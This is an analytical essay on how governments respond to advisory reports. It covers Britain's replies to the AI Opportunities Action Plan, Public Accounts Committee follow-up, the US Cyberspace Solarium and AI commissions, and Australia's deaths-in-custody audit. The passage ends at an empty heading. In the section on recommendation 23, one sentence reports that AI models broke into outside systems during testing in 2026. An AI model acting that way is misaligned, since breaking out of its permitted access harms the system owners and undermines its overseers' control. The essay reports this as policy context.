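The British government's reply to a 2025 report on AI appears at first to accept it wholesale. The report, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, made 50 recommendations on how Britain should build, use and profit from AI. The government had commissioned it from Matt Clifford, a technology investor, within days of winning the 2024 election. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the official reply under the same title, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), on 13 January 2025, the day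 the plan came out. In a foreword, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, wrote that he was happy to endorse the plan and take its recommendations forward.

DSIT answered "Agree" to 47 of the 50 recommendations. It partially agreed with recommendation 13, on a licensed set of British media for training AI, and with recommendation 21, on using the immigration system to attract graduates. Recommendation 24 asked for copyright rules on text and data mining, the automated copying of works for analysis, to be at least as competitive as the EU's. DSIT replied only that the government had launched a consultation.

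This is 94% agreement, against 39% for the committees in Caygill's study even with partial acceptance included. A parliamentary committee chooses its own subject and may have an opposition chair. Clifford was commissioned by the government that would reply, and officials evidently reviewed the recommendations before publication, since the reply already contained delivery dates for them. The contrast is what one would expect if governments agree most readily with advisers they have picked, though one plan can't establish a rule.

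In 13 of the 47 replies, DSIT answered "Agree" but undertook only to explore, scope or consider the idea.

| Part of the plan | Items | "Agree" | "Agree", but only to explore, scope or consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing infrastructure (1–6) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Data (7–13) | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Skills and talent (14–22) | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Regulation, safety and assurance (23–30) | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| AI in government (31–42) | 12 | 12 | 5 |
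| Links between the public and private sectors (43–46) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Business adoption (47–49) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A national stake in frontier AI (50) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 47 | 13 |

DSIT gave recommendations 7 to 12 the same reply, word for word. It would "explore how it will take forward this recommendation" while developing the National Data Library, a planned service for sharing public data with researchers. Yet the six recommendations differ greatly. One was to publish guidelines on releasing data, which would count as small on Caygill's scale, and another was to pay for new data sets and the means of collecting them.

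In its reply, DSIT also narrowed some of the recommendations it agreed to. Clifford wanted the government to require all regulators to report each year on how they had enabled AI innovation, but DSIT agreed that departments would request such reports from regulators with significant AI activities. Clifford proposed mandating reusable and open-source code, and DSIT committed to it "whenever appropriate".

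A coder who scores each reply by its first word would give all 47 the top score. A coder who reads the full replies would probably lower the 13 exploratory ones to 3, alongside other promises of further consideration, and the two narrowed ones to 4. The full acceptance rate would then fall from 94% to 64%. The coding rules allow either reading, since they give a 5 to any reply in which the government states that it agrees.

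Some recommendations were hard to refuse. Recommendation 43 was to "procure smartly from the AI ecosystem", and DSIT replied only that it agreed and would procure smartly from the AI ecosystem, a commitment that no one could later show it had broken. Other recommendations overlap. Recommendation 46 asked for quick wins, and DSIT's list of these included a pilot of the AI Knowledge Hub and an AI lead for each of the government's missions, which it had already promised in its replies to recommendations 45 and 31. One action can therefore count towards two acceptances, and later towards two successes.

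### Thirty-eight out of fifty

In a follow-up report a year later, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), DSIT said the government had "met our commitments against 38 of the 50 actions". These commitments come from the government's reply and are often weaker than what Clifford asked for. If DSIT agreed to explore an idea, it could in principle meet that commitment by exploring it.

The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* reports that the prime minister's own data science team built the public dashboard that accompanied the figures. The government therefore wrote the replies, set the standard and assessed its own progress. techUK, a trade body that welcomed the plan, noted in *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026) that the government had moved fastest on foundations such as planning, skills programmes and new institutions. Many of the actions closest to practical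 results were still in progress, including rolling out AI pilots nationally and resolving regulatory uncertainty. The total of 38 dates from January 2026 and may change, since officials can update the dashboard.

DSIT's progress report still describes a good deal of activity, some of it on recommendations that had received the weakest replies. Most entries in the last column below come from that report, but the one on text and data mining is the judgement of Lewis Silkin, a law firm.

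| Recommendation | Reply, January 2025 | Position, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4: zones for building AI data centres | Agree | Five zones designated, with most delivery still ahead |
| 7–12: National Data Library | Agree, will explore | Over £100 million allocated and guidelines published |
| 13: licensed British media for AI training | Partially agree | Pilot marketplace with 12 cultural institutions |
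| 20: a government headhunting team | Agree, will consider | Team at work, recruiting for the AI Security Institute |
| 21: visas for AI graduates | Partially agree | Several skilled-worker and founder routes widened |
| 24: text and data mining rules | Consultation launched | No work on reform |
| 50: a unit to build Britain's stake in frontier AI | Agree | Sovereign AI Unit, with up to £500 million |

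DSIT agreed only to consider a headhunting team, but later set one up. It only partially agreed to the recommendations on media data and visas, and it acted on both, though not always in the form Clifford proposed. For this plan, the firmness of the government's replies did not reliably predict what it did.

None of DSIT's replies to the recommendations on regulation, safety and assurance was merely exploratory, but Lewis Silkin calculated that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. If the firm was counting the eight items under that heading, the government had met four of them and 34 of the other 42, or 81%. The gap is large, but with so few items it could be due to chance. If the 12 unmet items had been spread at random across the plan, four or more would have been among those eight about 8% of the time.

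Only two of the eight recommendations, 23 and 29, deal mainly with safety. Recommendation 29 asked for investment in tools that check whether AI systems work as claimed, and by January 2026 the government had created an £11 million fund for such work, due to open for applications that spring. Several others asked regulators to promote AI, for instance through sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision and relaxed rules.

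### The promises attached to recommendation 23

Recommendation 23 was that the government should keep supporting and expanding the AI Safety Institute, the public body that tests advanced AI models, so it could do more research. DSIT agreed and went further. It said it would confirm the institute's funding in the coming spending reviews and consult on legislation to protect the public from the critical risks of the most powerful models. It also intended to make the institute a statutory body, which is set up by an Act of Parliament and which ministers can't abolish without changing the law. The delivery date in the table was spring 2025.

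The government kept its promise on funding, giving the institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, £240 million in the 2025 spending review. DSIT says the institute had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models by January 2026. Ministers added £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The January 2026 progress report doesn't mention the other two promises, legislation on powerful models and a new legal status for the institute. Its pages on safety and regulation cover the institute's research, assurance, sandboxes and funding for regulators. The law firm Lewis Silkin wrote at the time that a year of promises had produced little binding AI law. It guessed that American caution about regulation had discouraged other governments.

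Pressure for a law grew during 2026, after AI models broke into outside systems during testing. In September a backbench MP, Alex Sobel, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would legislate "wherever necessary". He announced amendments to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament, to cover loss-of-control risks and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

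These amendments are narrower than the law on powerful models that DSIT had promised to consult on. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Polo added that the duty to report incidents might fall on the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an attack, rather than on AI companies.

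The institute also seems to have remained part of a government department. Its directors published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 30 November 2026, and the standard text at the foot of that web page still described the institute as a research organisation within DSIT. That text may be out of date, so it is weak evidence by itself. But the change would need an Act of Parliament, and neither ITPro nor Infosecurity Magazine mentions one in its account of the October plans.

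The government's score on recommendation 23 depends on whether it is judged against the recommendation or against DSIT's reply. Clifford recommended continued support and growth for the institute, which it received. DSIT's reply made three promises, and almost two years later the government had delivered one. A tally with one line per recommendation leaves out the other two promises, because they were not part of any recommendation.

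Within this one plan, the size of the step required explains the outcomes at least as well as whether a measure concerned growth or safety. The government put money into safety through the institute, while recommendation 24, a text and data mining reform meant to help AI companies, stalled. That reform and the safety promises that lapsed all needed changes in the law, whereas the government could fund an institute, designate a zone or recruit specialists without new legislation. This matches Caygill's scale, on which requests for more money rank well below requests for legislation.

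## Tracking whether accepted recommendations are carried out

DSIT assessed its own progress when it counted 38 of its 50 AI commitments as met. British departments also assess their own progress on recommendations from the Public Accounts Committee. In Australia, a minister hired a consulting firm to audit the response to a royal commission, and in the United States, a successor body reassesses a cybersecurity commission's recommendations every year. The choice of assessor affects the score and the kinds of failure it reveals, including when a government accepts a whole report and then quietly drops some of its recommendations.

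### Departments that grade themselves

Departments accept nearly 90% of the Public Accounts Committee's recommendations, compared with 40% for other departmental committees, according to *Does government implement recommendations from the Public Accounts Committee?* (Elston and Zhang, 2022). The committee has unusual advantages, since it can hold a department's most senior civil servant personally responsible for spending, and the Treasury often sees it as an ally because both want value for money.

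In December 2010 the Commons passed a motion from the committee's chair, Margaret Hodge. It called on the government to implement every recommendation it had accepted, and on ministers to make a statement about any not implemented after a year. Since January 2012 the Treasury has published reports in which departments state their progress.

Elston and Zhang followed all 615 of the committee's recommendations from 2010 to 2012 through the first 14 progress reports, up to November 2020. The government had accepted 524 actions, and departments reported 93.7% of them as implemented. The government withdrew its acceptance of another 2.7%, new reports or policy changes superseded 1.5%, and departments gave no update on a further 1.5%. One action, on debt collection by the Department for Education, was still in progress. If each accepted action corresponds to one recommendation, departments reported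 implementing about 80% of the committee's recommendations.

Much less is known about how quickly departments finished the actions, because only 110 of the 524 have both a target date and a completion date. Of those 110, departments reported finishing about a third within six months of the original target, early or late, and two-thirds (about 73) within 12 months. Departments can move their targets. Measured against the revised dates, they finished 11 more actions within six months of the target, and none more than 24 months late.

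Departments were quickest and most thorough with recommendations to change internal management, and with those on the guidance and control of public bodies that operate at arm's length from ministers. They were slowest with requests for analysis, research and data, and completed the fewest of those. Such requests tend to rank as small on Caygill's scale, so some recommendations that are easy to accept are evidently slow to finish.

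Elston and Zhang did not have the resources to check whether departments delivered what the committee asked for, so the 93.7% is best treated as an upper limit. They also found signs of gaming. In November 2011 the committee recommended that the Department of Health clarify its rules on personal budgets, which let people choose their own social care, and develop a complaints process. The department accepted, revised its timetable three times and settled on April 2016. It then certified the action as complete without the appeal system it had promised, offering only further work on appeals by April 2020.

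A second case began in early 2012, when the committee asked the government to release the information it used to judge local flood authorities' plans. The environment department set a target three years away and promised an evaluation by then. It closed the action early without the evaluation and pointed to already public material. In both cases a department carried out part of a recommendation it had accepted and recorded all of it as done. Counting completed items doesn't reveal this kind of selective uptake, because it happens within a single recommendation.

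Governments sometimes report their own failure to carry out recommendations they accepted. In 2018 the committee asked the Ministry of Defence to plan for no more than 10% of military family homes to be empty within three years. The ministry agreed and set a target date of March 2022. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes Progress Report* (2025), the 22nd in the series, still lists the recommendation as open, with a new target date of November 2026. In September 2025, 8,926 of the 47,045 homes, or nearly 19%, were empty. The committee's numerical target made it hard for the ministry to declare success early. The ministry needs some of the empty homes for families on the move and is repairing others, but it attributes part of the problem to past shortages of money and the lack of a clear strategy.

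The journal article *Implementing public accounts committee recommendations* (2022) concludes that the Treasury's progress reports give rich data on many individual recommendations but little on the timeliness or quality of the work. Elston and Zhang want the Treasury to fix the reporting dates, require exact completion dates and set rules on when a department may call an action complete. The latest edition, *Treasury Minutes progress report* (2026), came out in June and covers parliamentary sessions back to 2010–12. The previous edition went back only to 2017–19.

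### A successor body that regrades every year

The US Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to work out how the country should defend itself against cyberattacks. The commission's March 2020 report made 82 recommendations, and later white papers brought the total to 116. Congress also asked for a yearly review of how far they had been carried out. After the commission closed in late 2021, a successor called CSC 2.0 continued the reviews. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that CSC 2.0 is led by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank.

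Mark Montgomery, one of the graders in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025), was the commission's executive director, so CSC 2.0 is grading how others have treated advice that one of its own graders helped produce. It has a reason to grade generously, to show that the commission mattered, and a reason to grade harshly, to press for action. It has no power over the agencies concerned and relies mainly on public documents, such as laws, budgets and news reports.

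Ma and Montgomery give each recommendation one of five grades. It is "implemented" if Congress has passed a law containing it, the president has issued an order, or someone has taken other definitive action. It is "nearing implementation" if a law or order has a clear path to approval, or if existing law or policy covers part of it. It is "on track" if officials are considering it or there are measurable signs of progress, and "progress limited" if nobody has rejected it but no known action is under way. The lowest grade, "significant barriers", is for recommendations they don't expect to move forward unless a crisis prompts action.

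Converted from percentages into numbers of recommendations, the grades for the original 82 are:

| Grade | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 18 | 25 | 33 | 39 | 29 |
| Nearing implementation | 11 | 23 | 23 | 26 | 28 |
| On track | 36 | 22 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| Progress limited | 13 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Significant barriers | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The implemented share rose every year to 48% in 2024, then fell to 35% in 2025. An auditor who checked only in 2024 would have recorded 48% and seen no sign that it could fall. Ma and Montgomery put the loss at nearly a quarter of the implemented items, but the table shows a net fall of ten out of 39, or 26%. They make a larger slip elsewhere in their assessment, writing that more than three-quarters of all 116 recommendations are implemented or nearly so, when their own chart shows 79 of 116, or 68%.

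Partisan hostility to the administration that took office in January 2025 is unlikely to explain the lower grades. According to CPO Magazine, the think tank had generally supported Trump administration policies, and the 2025 assessment broke from that pattern.

### How finished items came undone

The commission recommended a cyber bureau in the State Department. The department opened one in April 2022, and Congress then wrote it into law. Its first head, Nathaniel Fick, left in January 2025, and nine months later the administration had not nominated a replacement. Ma and Montgomery lowered the grade from full to partial implementation because cuts to funding and staff threatened the bureau's work.

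The law that created the bureau was still in force, so the item should have kept its grade under the written definition. Ma and Montgomery in effect graded it on whether the bureau could still do its job. That is a better test, but they don't seem to have applied it consistently. They write that a law passed for 2021 fully implemented another recommendation, for a joint cyber planning cell, but they also report that staff losses there had stalled plans to bring in hundreds of partner organisations. Stricter grading of some items may therefore explain some of the fall in 2025.

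Other reversals are clear by any standard. The Biden administration re-established a centre for combining intelligence on cyber threats, as the commission had advised, but in August 2025 the director of national intelligence announced its closure. President Biden carried out a recommendation on security in government purchasing through an executive order in May 2021, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the purchasing rules that would drop provisions not required by statute, including cybersecurity safeguards. In January 2025 Biden ordered federal contractors to submit evidence that their software was secure, and Trump removed that requirement less than five months later.

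Recommendations that Congress had turned into law held up better, but only partly. Congress created the post of national cyber director on the commission's advice, and the Senate confirmed the third person to hold it in August 2025. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main civilian cyber defence agency, kept the subpoena power that Congress had given it but lost nearly a third of its workforce. A statute makes it harder for a new president to abolish an office or a power, but does much less to protect the money and staff that the recommendation depended on.

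CSC 2.0's *Annual Assessments* page lists five editions, published between August 2021 and October 2025. No sixth seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the 35% figure is more than a year old and doesn't include any losses or recoveries since then.

### The disputed audit of Australia's record on deaths in custody

Between 1987 and 1991 an Australian royal commission investigated the deaths of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in police cells and prisons. It found that Aboriginal people in custody did not die at a higher rate than other prisoners, but that the authorities took them into custody far more often. Many of its 339 recommendations therefore concern arrest, sentencing, health, schooling and self-determination as well as the safety of cells. The recommendations have 547 separate parts, according to the National Indigenous Australians Agency's *Review of the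 implementation of the Royal Commission into Aboriginal Deaths in Custody*.

In 2017 the minister for Indigenous affairs, Nigel Scullion, commissioned an independent review from the consulting firm Deloitte. The firm searched documents for relevant government actions, then asked the federal, state and territory governments for any it had missed. Deloitte Access Economics' *Review of the implementation of the recommendations of the Royal Commission* (2018) rated 64% of the recommendations as complete, 14% as mostly complete, 16% as partially complete and 6% as not implemented. The headline figure of 78% combines the first two grades.

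The 78% figure averages nine governments with equal weight, so the small Australian Capital Territory counts as much as New South Wales. Deloitte also graded governments' actions without assessing whether they had worked. It noted that since the royal commission the Indigenous share of the prison population had doubled, while the death rate of Indigenous people in custody had halved.

Academics published a critical statement two months after the review reached the Senate, and updated it in *30 Years On* (Anthony, Jordan and colleagues, 2021). They call the 78% "highly questionable". They object that Deloitte relied on information from the agencies under review and did little to check whether the actions they listed were relevant, and that some of those actions had since been reversed. Deloitte chose the grades, but most of the evidence came from the governments themselves, so on this account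 the audit was closer to self-reporting than the word "independent" implies.

The critics' best example is recommendation 188, which asked governments to negotiate with Aboriginal organisations over how to apply self-determination to policies that affect Aboriginal people. Deloitte rated it as fully implemented everywhere. But the federal government abolished the elected national Indigenous commission in 2004–05, and later stopped funding another national representative body, which became insolvent in 2019. Deloitte's top grade means that no further action is required, so it is a poor fit for a recommendation that describes a continuing way of governing.

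Several of the other objections do less to weaken the headline figure of 78%. Deloitte rated two recommendations on fines as partially or fully implemented in nearly all jurisdictions, but Anthony and colleagues point out that many states and territories could still imprison people for unpaid fines. One recommendation was that governments consider an amnesty on old warrants, and the other was that non-payment should not automatically lead to prison. A state could carry out both and still jail some people who don't pay. Recommendations that Deloitte rated as only partially implemented were not counted in the 78%.

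Anthony and colleagues also cite outcomes, estimating that an average of 16 Indigenous people a year have died in custody since the royal commission, compared with 10 a year in the decade it examined. The death rate can still have halved, as Deloitte found, because far more Indigenous people are now in prison. The higher number of deaths shows that governments have not achieved what the commission wanted, but for many recommendations it doesn't show that they skipped a specific step. Outcomes do show whether governments carried out the few recommendations that called for an outcome, such as Recommendation 62, which called for an urgent reduction in the rate at which Aboriginal children enter the criminal justice system.

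The critics dispute selected items rather than regrading all 339, so the size of Deloitte's error is unknown. Correcting recommendation 188 alone would lower the 78% figure by about 0.3 points, and lowering it to 50% would take about 95 such corrections. The critics' 2018 claim that governments had implemented "very few" of the recommendations goes well beyond the cases they set out. But Deloitte's method probably does overstate implementation, since agencies have more reason to mention what they did than what they later undid.

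During protests over deaths in custody in mid-2020, Ken Wyatt, the minister for Indigenous Australians, tweeted that the Australian government had fully or mostly implemented 91% of the recommendations for which it was responsible. That percentage excludes 116 recommendations that are solely the responsibility of the states and territories, which run most police forces and prisons. In April 2026, 35 years after the royal commission reported, National Indigenous Times' *‘Ongoing massacre’* still reported Deloitte's figure of 78% alongside the academics' assessment of it.

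None of Deloitte's four grades covers a step that a government took and later reversed. The European Commission (2026) also had no grade for reversals when it reviewed progress on 58 digital policy recommendations, addressed to itself and to member states, on a scale from "no" to "significant" progress. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a campaign group, uses a scale that includes backsliding. According to Agence Europe's *More than 60% of European Commission’s recommendations remain unimplemented, according to Liberties* (2026), the group put 13% of the Commission's 2025 rule-of-law recommendations in that category, found no progress on 61% and rated none as fully implemented. The two sets of recommendations differ too much for their scores to be compared.

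### Whole reports, partly implemented

Of the three designs, the British progress reports come closest to showing what happens to a report after acceptance, because they group open items by report. In December 2025 the Treasury listed 110 of the Public Accounts Committee's reports from the 2017–19 session as completed and two as open. The report on military homes had one recommendation left, on empty properties. The report on the Help to Buy loans for purchasers of new homes still needed a further evaluation of the scheme, among other things. "Completed" covers only the recommendations that the government accepted. By their own account, departments had carried out all of these in nearly every report and had only a few left in the other two.

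Elston and Zhang's summary combines the results of its 524 actions instead of listing them by report. It therefore can't show whether the failed actions were scattered or came mainly from a few reports, and it doesn't give enough information to calculate a clustering coefficient. CSC 2.0 and Deloitte each tracked one commission's recommendations, so they can show a government treating those recommendations differently from one another, but not how results vary between reports.

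The yearly grades give an example of how shared timing can make recommendations from one report fail together. Many of the setbacks of 2025 came from one administration's budget cuts, closures and executive orders. Such shocks can disrupt implementation for years after the official reply, so a high clustering coefficient for implementation is weaker evidence of block decisions than a high one for acceptance.

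Some evidence suggests that the unfinished recommendations are the more demanding ones, though this is harder to establish. Deloitte rated 82% of the recommendations on the justice system as complete, but only 55% of those on alternatives to custody, which call for police and courts to lock up fewer people. Self-determination, which requires governments to give up some control, was also among the lowest-scoring themes. Most of the gradings that Anthony and colleagues contest in detail concern alternatives to custody, so if they are right, the gap is wider than Deloitte found. In the American case, Congress showed no interest in new cybersecurity committees, which would have taken work away from existing ones, and it had not passed the recommended national laws on data privacy and breach notification. Many of the military recommendations, by contrast, passed in the annual defence bill.

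However, the slowest group in Elston and Zhang's data was analysis and research, which usually costs little and offends few people. A recommendation can also stay unfinished because its wording sets a clear test, as with the empty homes, while a vaguer and more expensive one is counted as complete. None of the graders scored the recommendations for cost or difficulty beforehand, so the effect of cost can't be separated from that of topic, wording or the need for legislation. Rating the 524 accepted actions on Caygill's strength scale and recording which report each came from would test whether departments drop the larger requests and whether their failures cluster by report.

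## Comparing commissions, and the US commission on AI

Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, compared 55 commissions to find out whether some kinds do better than others. They were all the national security commissions that Congress or the executive branch created under presidents from Ronald Reagan to George W. Bush (1981–2009). *What Makes Commissions Successful* (Tama and Kirchhoff, 2019) is a memo that summarised his findings for a new American commission on AI. That commission's later record offers a test of the findings.

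For each commission, Tama picked the recommendations that received the most attention in its report and checked whether the government had adopted each one fully, partially or not at all within two years. The results differ sharply between crisis commissions, which governments set up after a disaster or scandal, and agenda commissions, which they set up to develop policy without a crisis.

| Key recommendations | Crisis commissions | Agenda commissions |
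|---|---|---|
| Adopted in full | 56% | 31% |
| Adopted in part | 15% | 17% |
| Not adopted | 29% | 52% |

These percentages are not comparable with the British ones, because Caygill coded even minor requests, while Tama coded only the recommendations that a commission had stressed. An agenda commission that had 31% of its stressed recommendations adopted in full may have done better than a select committee that had 39% of all its recommendations accepted at least in part.

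Tama counts a recommendation as adopted once it becomes law or policy, reasoning that most commissions disband before anyone carries out their proposals. *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012) discusses the book in which Tama first published this research. One of the reviewers, Glenn Hastedt, accepts Tama's reasoning but points to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which the government set up on the 9/11 Commission's recommendation and which was then "virtually invisible" under two presidents.

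### Crisis, creator and mandate

Tama's theory is that reform often stalls because the parties can't agree on a position, and that a respected bipartisan commission can supply one. It follows that commissions should have more influence if they respond to a crisis, if the executive branch creates them, and if their mandate is narrow. In *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, Tama (2011) tested these three hypotheses on an earlier version of the data with 51 commissions, and also tested the rival hypothesis that a panel's expertise determines its influence.

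Besides counting adopted recommendations, Tama interviewed 209 commissioners, staff members and government officials and asked them to rate a commission's effect on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large). The average ratings ranged from 1.33 for a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces to 4.61 for the 9/11 Commission. The median was 2.95.

The evidence largely supported all three hypotheses, with crisis origin the most important condition. A crisis puts pressure on politicians to act, but the pressure fades quickly. This helps explain the second result, because Congress takes longer than the executive branch to set up a panel and appoint its members. Congressional panels also tend to be larger and more ideologically mixed, which makes agreement harder. A commission with a narrow mandate can finish sooner, and its proposals have to satisfy fewer interests. Expertise mattered less than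 political credibility.

Even so, Congress has kept creating commissions. *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Tama, 2011) reports that it set up 29 of the 45 national security panels created since 1993. The most highly rated panel, the 9/11 Commission, was created by Congress and had a broad mandate, so it fitted only one of the three hypotheses. But it had a unanimous report and a long public campaign for its proposals, and Tama's case studies suggest that both help.

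Even that commission did not get its main recommendation adopted in full. It wanted a director of national intelligence with authority over all the intelligence agencies. Congress created the post but removed meaningful control over budgets and staff after the Defense Department complained.

### Did the commissions cause the reforms?

Crises complicate the comparison because they lead to both commissions and demand for reform. Some of the 56% would have become law or policy without a report. Most commission recommendations are also old ideas, as Tama acknowledges. Proposals for a national intelligence director dated back to at least 1971, and Lee Hamilton, a leader of the 9/11 Commission, had endorsed the idea before the commission began work.

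Tama's best evidence that commissions still matter is the timing of the intelligence reforms. Congress reorganised the agencies in 2004, after the commission reported, rather than straight after the attacks, even though President Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees had at first opposed the changes. This is persuasive for one famous case, but the percentages can't show how often the same thing happened elsewhere.

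When officials create a panel to support something they already want, a high adoption rate also partly reflects their own influence. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, opposed the American military presence in Lebanon and backed the commission whose report hastened the withdrawal. Such sponsorship is most likely with executive commissions, because the people who appoint the members often have the power to act on the advice. Speed is a plausible reason for executive panels' better record, but presidents choosing advisers who already agree with them would produce the same result.

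The two-year limit makes some outcomes depend on luck. In January 2001 the Hart-Rudman Commission, an agenda commission, warned of a direct attack on American soil and proposed a homeland security agency. Officials largely ignored it until the attacks that September, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, 22 months after the report. If the attacks had come a few months later, the same recommendation might have counted as a failure. The Iraq Study Group was unlucky, because Bush rejected its main proposals in 2006 and Barack Obama, who adopted them as a candidate, took office after the two years had passed.

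The interview ratings avoid the time limit but have other problems. Loch Johnson, another reviewer, notes that a commission on terrorism led by Paul Bremer scored 3.08, although the government adopted none of its main recommendations in the next year and a half. The Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence scored 2.78, although Johnson credits it with many quiet changes inside the agencies. Johnson worked for Aspin-Brown and so is hardly neutral, but his objection about numbers is fair, because a median of six people rated each commission, and some were rated by only two.

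Amy Zegart, a political scientist who shared data with Tama, reached a much gloomier conclusion. Zegart reviewed 12 major commissions and task forces that examined American intelligence and counterterrorism between 1991 and the 2001 attacks. Most of them called for essentially the same reorganisation, and officials did little about it. Tama attributes the disagreement to Zegart requiring implementation rather than adoption, and to most panels of the 1990s not following a major crisis. The lack of a crisis fits Tama's own figures, in which the government adopted no part of about half of the agenda commissions' key proposals. Zegart's cases also show that refusals can be linked across reports. If officials turn down a reorganisation that a dozen panels propose, counting recommendations gives a dozen refusals for what was arguably one decision.

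All of this evidence comes from national security. Tama expects crises to help domestic commissions too, but notes that proposals on taxes and spending affect most Americans more directly and so meet stronger opposition.

### Were a few reports taken whole?

Tama's averages, like the British ones, can't show whether governments adopted a few reports whole or parts of many. Tama and Kirchhoff say that individual commissions varied a great deal around these averages. Some agenda commissions led to no significant change, while the best of them rivalled important crisis commissions.

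The difference between the two types can't account for much clustering by itself. Suppose half of the key recommendations came from each type, and every commission of a given type had the same chance of success. The overall rate of full adoption would be 43.5%, with a total variance of 0.435 × 0.565, or about 0.246. The variance between types would be 0.125², or about 0.016. Dividing the variance between types by the total variance gives a clustering coefficient of about 0.06, and other splits between the types give no higher value. The eight British inquiries had a coefficient of about 0.45 for outright acceptance. Tama's commissions would come near that only if success rates differed greatly among commissions of the same type.

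Tama coded only the main recommendations, so commissions that achieved nothing are weaker evidence of such differences than they seem. Agenda commissions' recommendations had, on average, a 48% chance of at least partial adoption. If each recommendation independently had that chance, about 14% of reports with three main recommendations would have none adopted, even in part, by luck alone, as would about 4% of reports with five.

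The interview ratings also give little support to the idea that governments adopted a few reports in full and ignored most of the others. If they had, the median should be close to 1, but it was almost exactly in the middle of the scale. However, some interviewees were rating commissions they had served on, which probably raised the scores.

An adoption count for each commission would settle whether governments treated each report as a block. The data set and tables behind the later study are in a public archive as Tama (2013), *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009*. Until someone calculates the coefficient, the published evidence supports real variation between reports but doesn't establish treatment as a block.

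### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, through the annual defence authorisation act. Its 15 members came from government, universities and industry, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Its prospects were poor under Tama's hypotheses, because no crisis had prompted it, Congress had created it, and its mandate was broad, covering research, the military, the workforce and relations with allies.

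Tama and Kirchhoff told the commissioners that "a betting political scientist" would expect about half of their recommendations to result in some government action. That forecast combines the 31% of agenda commissions' key recommendations that were fully adopted with the 17% that were partially adopted. Despite Tama's finding on narrow mandates, they advised a wide framing from the outset in their memo, because Congress had asked broad questions and the country had no national strategy on AI. They also treated the interim and final reports as the two main opportunities to win attention.

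The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence published its interim report, with 27 preliminary judgments, in November 2019. Its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) made concrete recommendations the following March, shortly after the president's budget request and while Congress was considering the defence bill for the 2021 fiscal year. The commissioners explained that holding back ideas until the final report would not serve the national interest, and promised new recommendations every quarter. They attached a funding table and draft legislative language. Each part could "stand alone as a discrete memo", which made it easy for Congress to adopt some parts without the others.

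Congress enacted the defence act on 1 January 2021. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021) lists the act's main AI measures, several of which closely resemble the commission's recommendations.

| Request, March 2020 | Defence act for 2021 |
|---|---|
| A steering committee on emerging technology, with three chairs, one of them the second-ranking official in the office of the director of national intelligence | The defense secretary may create a committee, which would end in October 2024. The intelligence official is not among the members listed |
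| The head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center to report to the defense secretary | The head reports to the deputy secretary instead of the chief information officer |
| A task force and a pilot for a National AI Research Resource, giving researchers shared computing power and data | A task force to study feasibility and write a plan |
| A new balance between personnel staff, hiring managers and leaders | The secretary must review hiring guidance and make leaders more responsible for results where needed |

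The first three would probably count as partial adoption in Tama's scheme. The third also shows how hard it is to assign credit. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, reports that it had a leading role in shaping the law on the research resource, and its summary doesn't attribute the provisions to the commission.

Two people have counted the commission's successes in the act. At a March 2021 hearing, recorded in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), subcommittee chairman Jim Langevin said that a package based on the first-quarter recommendations had yielded 13 provisions, most of them on the AI workforce. Tara Rigler, a former spokesperson for the commission, counted 19 recommendations in The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021). The totals differ at least partly because Langevin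 counted legal provisions from one quarterly memo, while Rigler counted recommendations from any source. Neither was disinterested, since Rigler had worked for the commission and Langevin had championed the package with Elise Stefanik, the subcommittee's senior Republican.

The summary of the March 2020 memo contains about 36 separate requests, depending on how one divides them. Thirteen provisions would therefore cover roughly a third, close to the typical full-adoption rate of 31% for agenda commissions' key recommendations. The comparison is rough because some of the 13 may have met a request only in part, and agencies could grant other requests without a law.

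Langevin's count also suggests that Congress was selective. About 15 of the 36 requests concerned hiring and training. If each provision corresponds to one request, Congress enacted at least seven of those 15 and at most six of the other 21. The hiring and training items included an AI course for personnel staff and a test of recruits' computational thinking. Both cost far less than the proposal to double federal spending on non-defence AI research to $2 billion.

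The bill itself probably helped, since its 4,517 pages had room for many small measures. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020) counted 26 of its own recommendations in the same act. Congress created both commissions without a crisis prompting it, and both did well by working through the annual defence bill. Rigler credited the AI commission with the State Department's creation of a cyberspace bureau in January 2021, which the Solarium commission had also recommended.

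### The final report and the duty to explain

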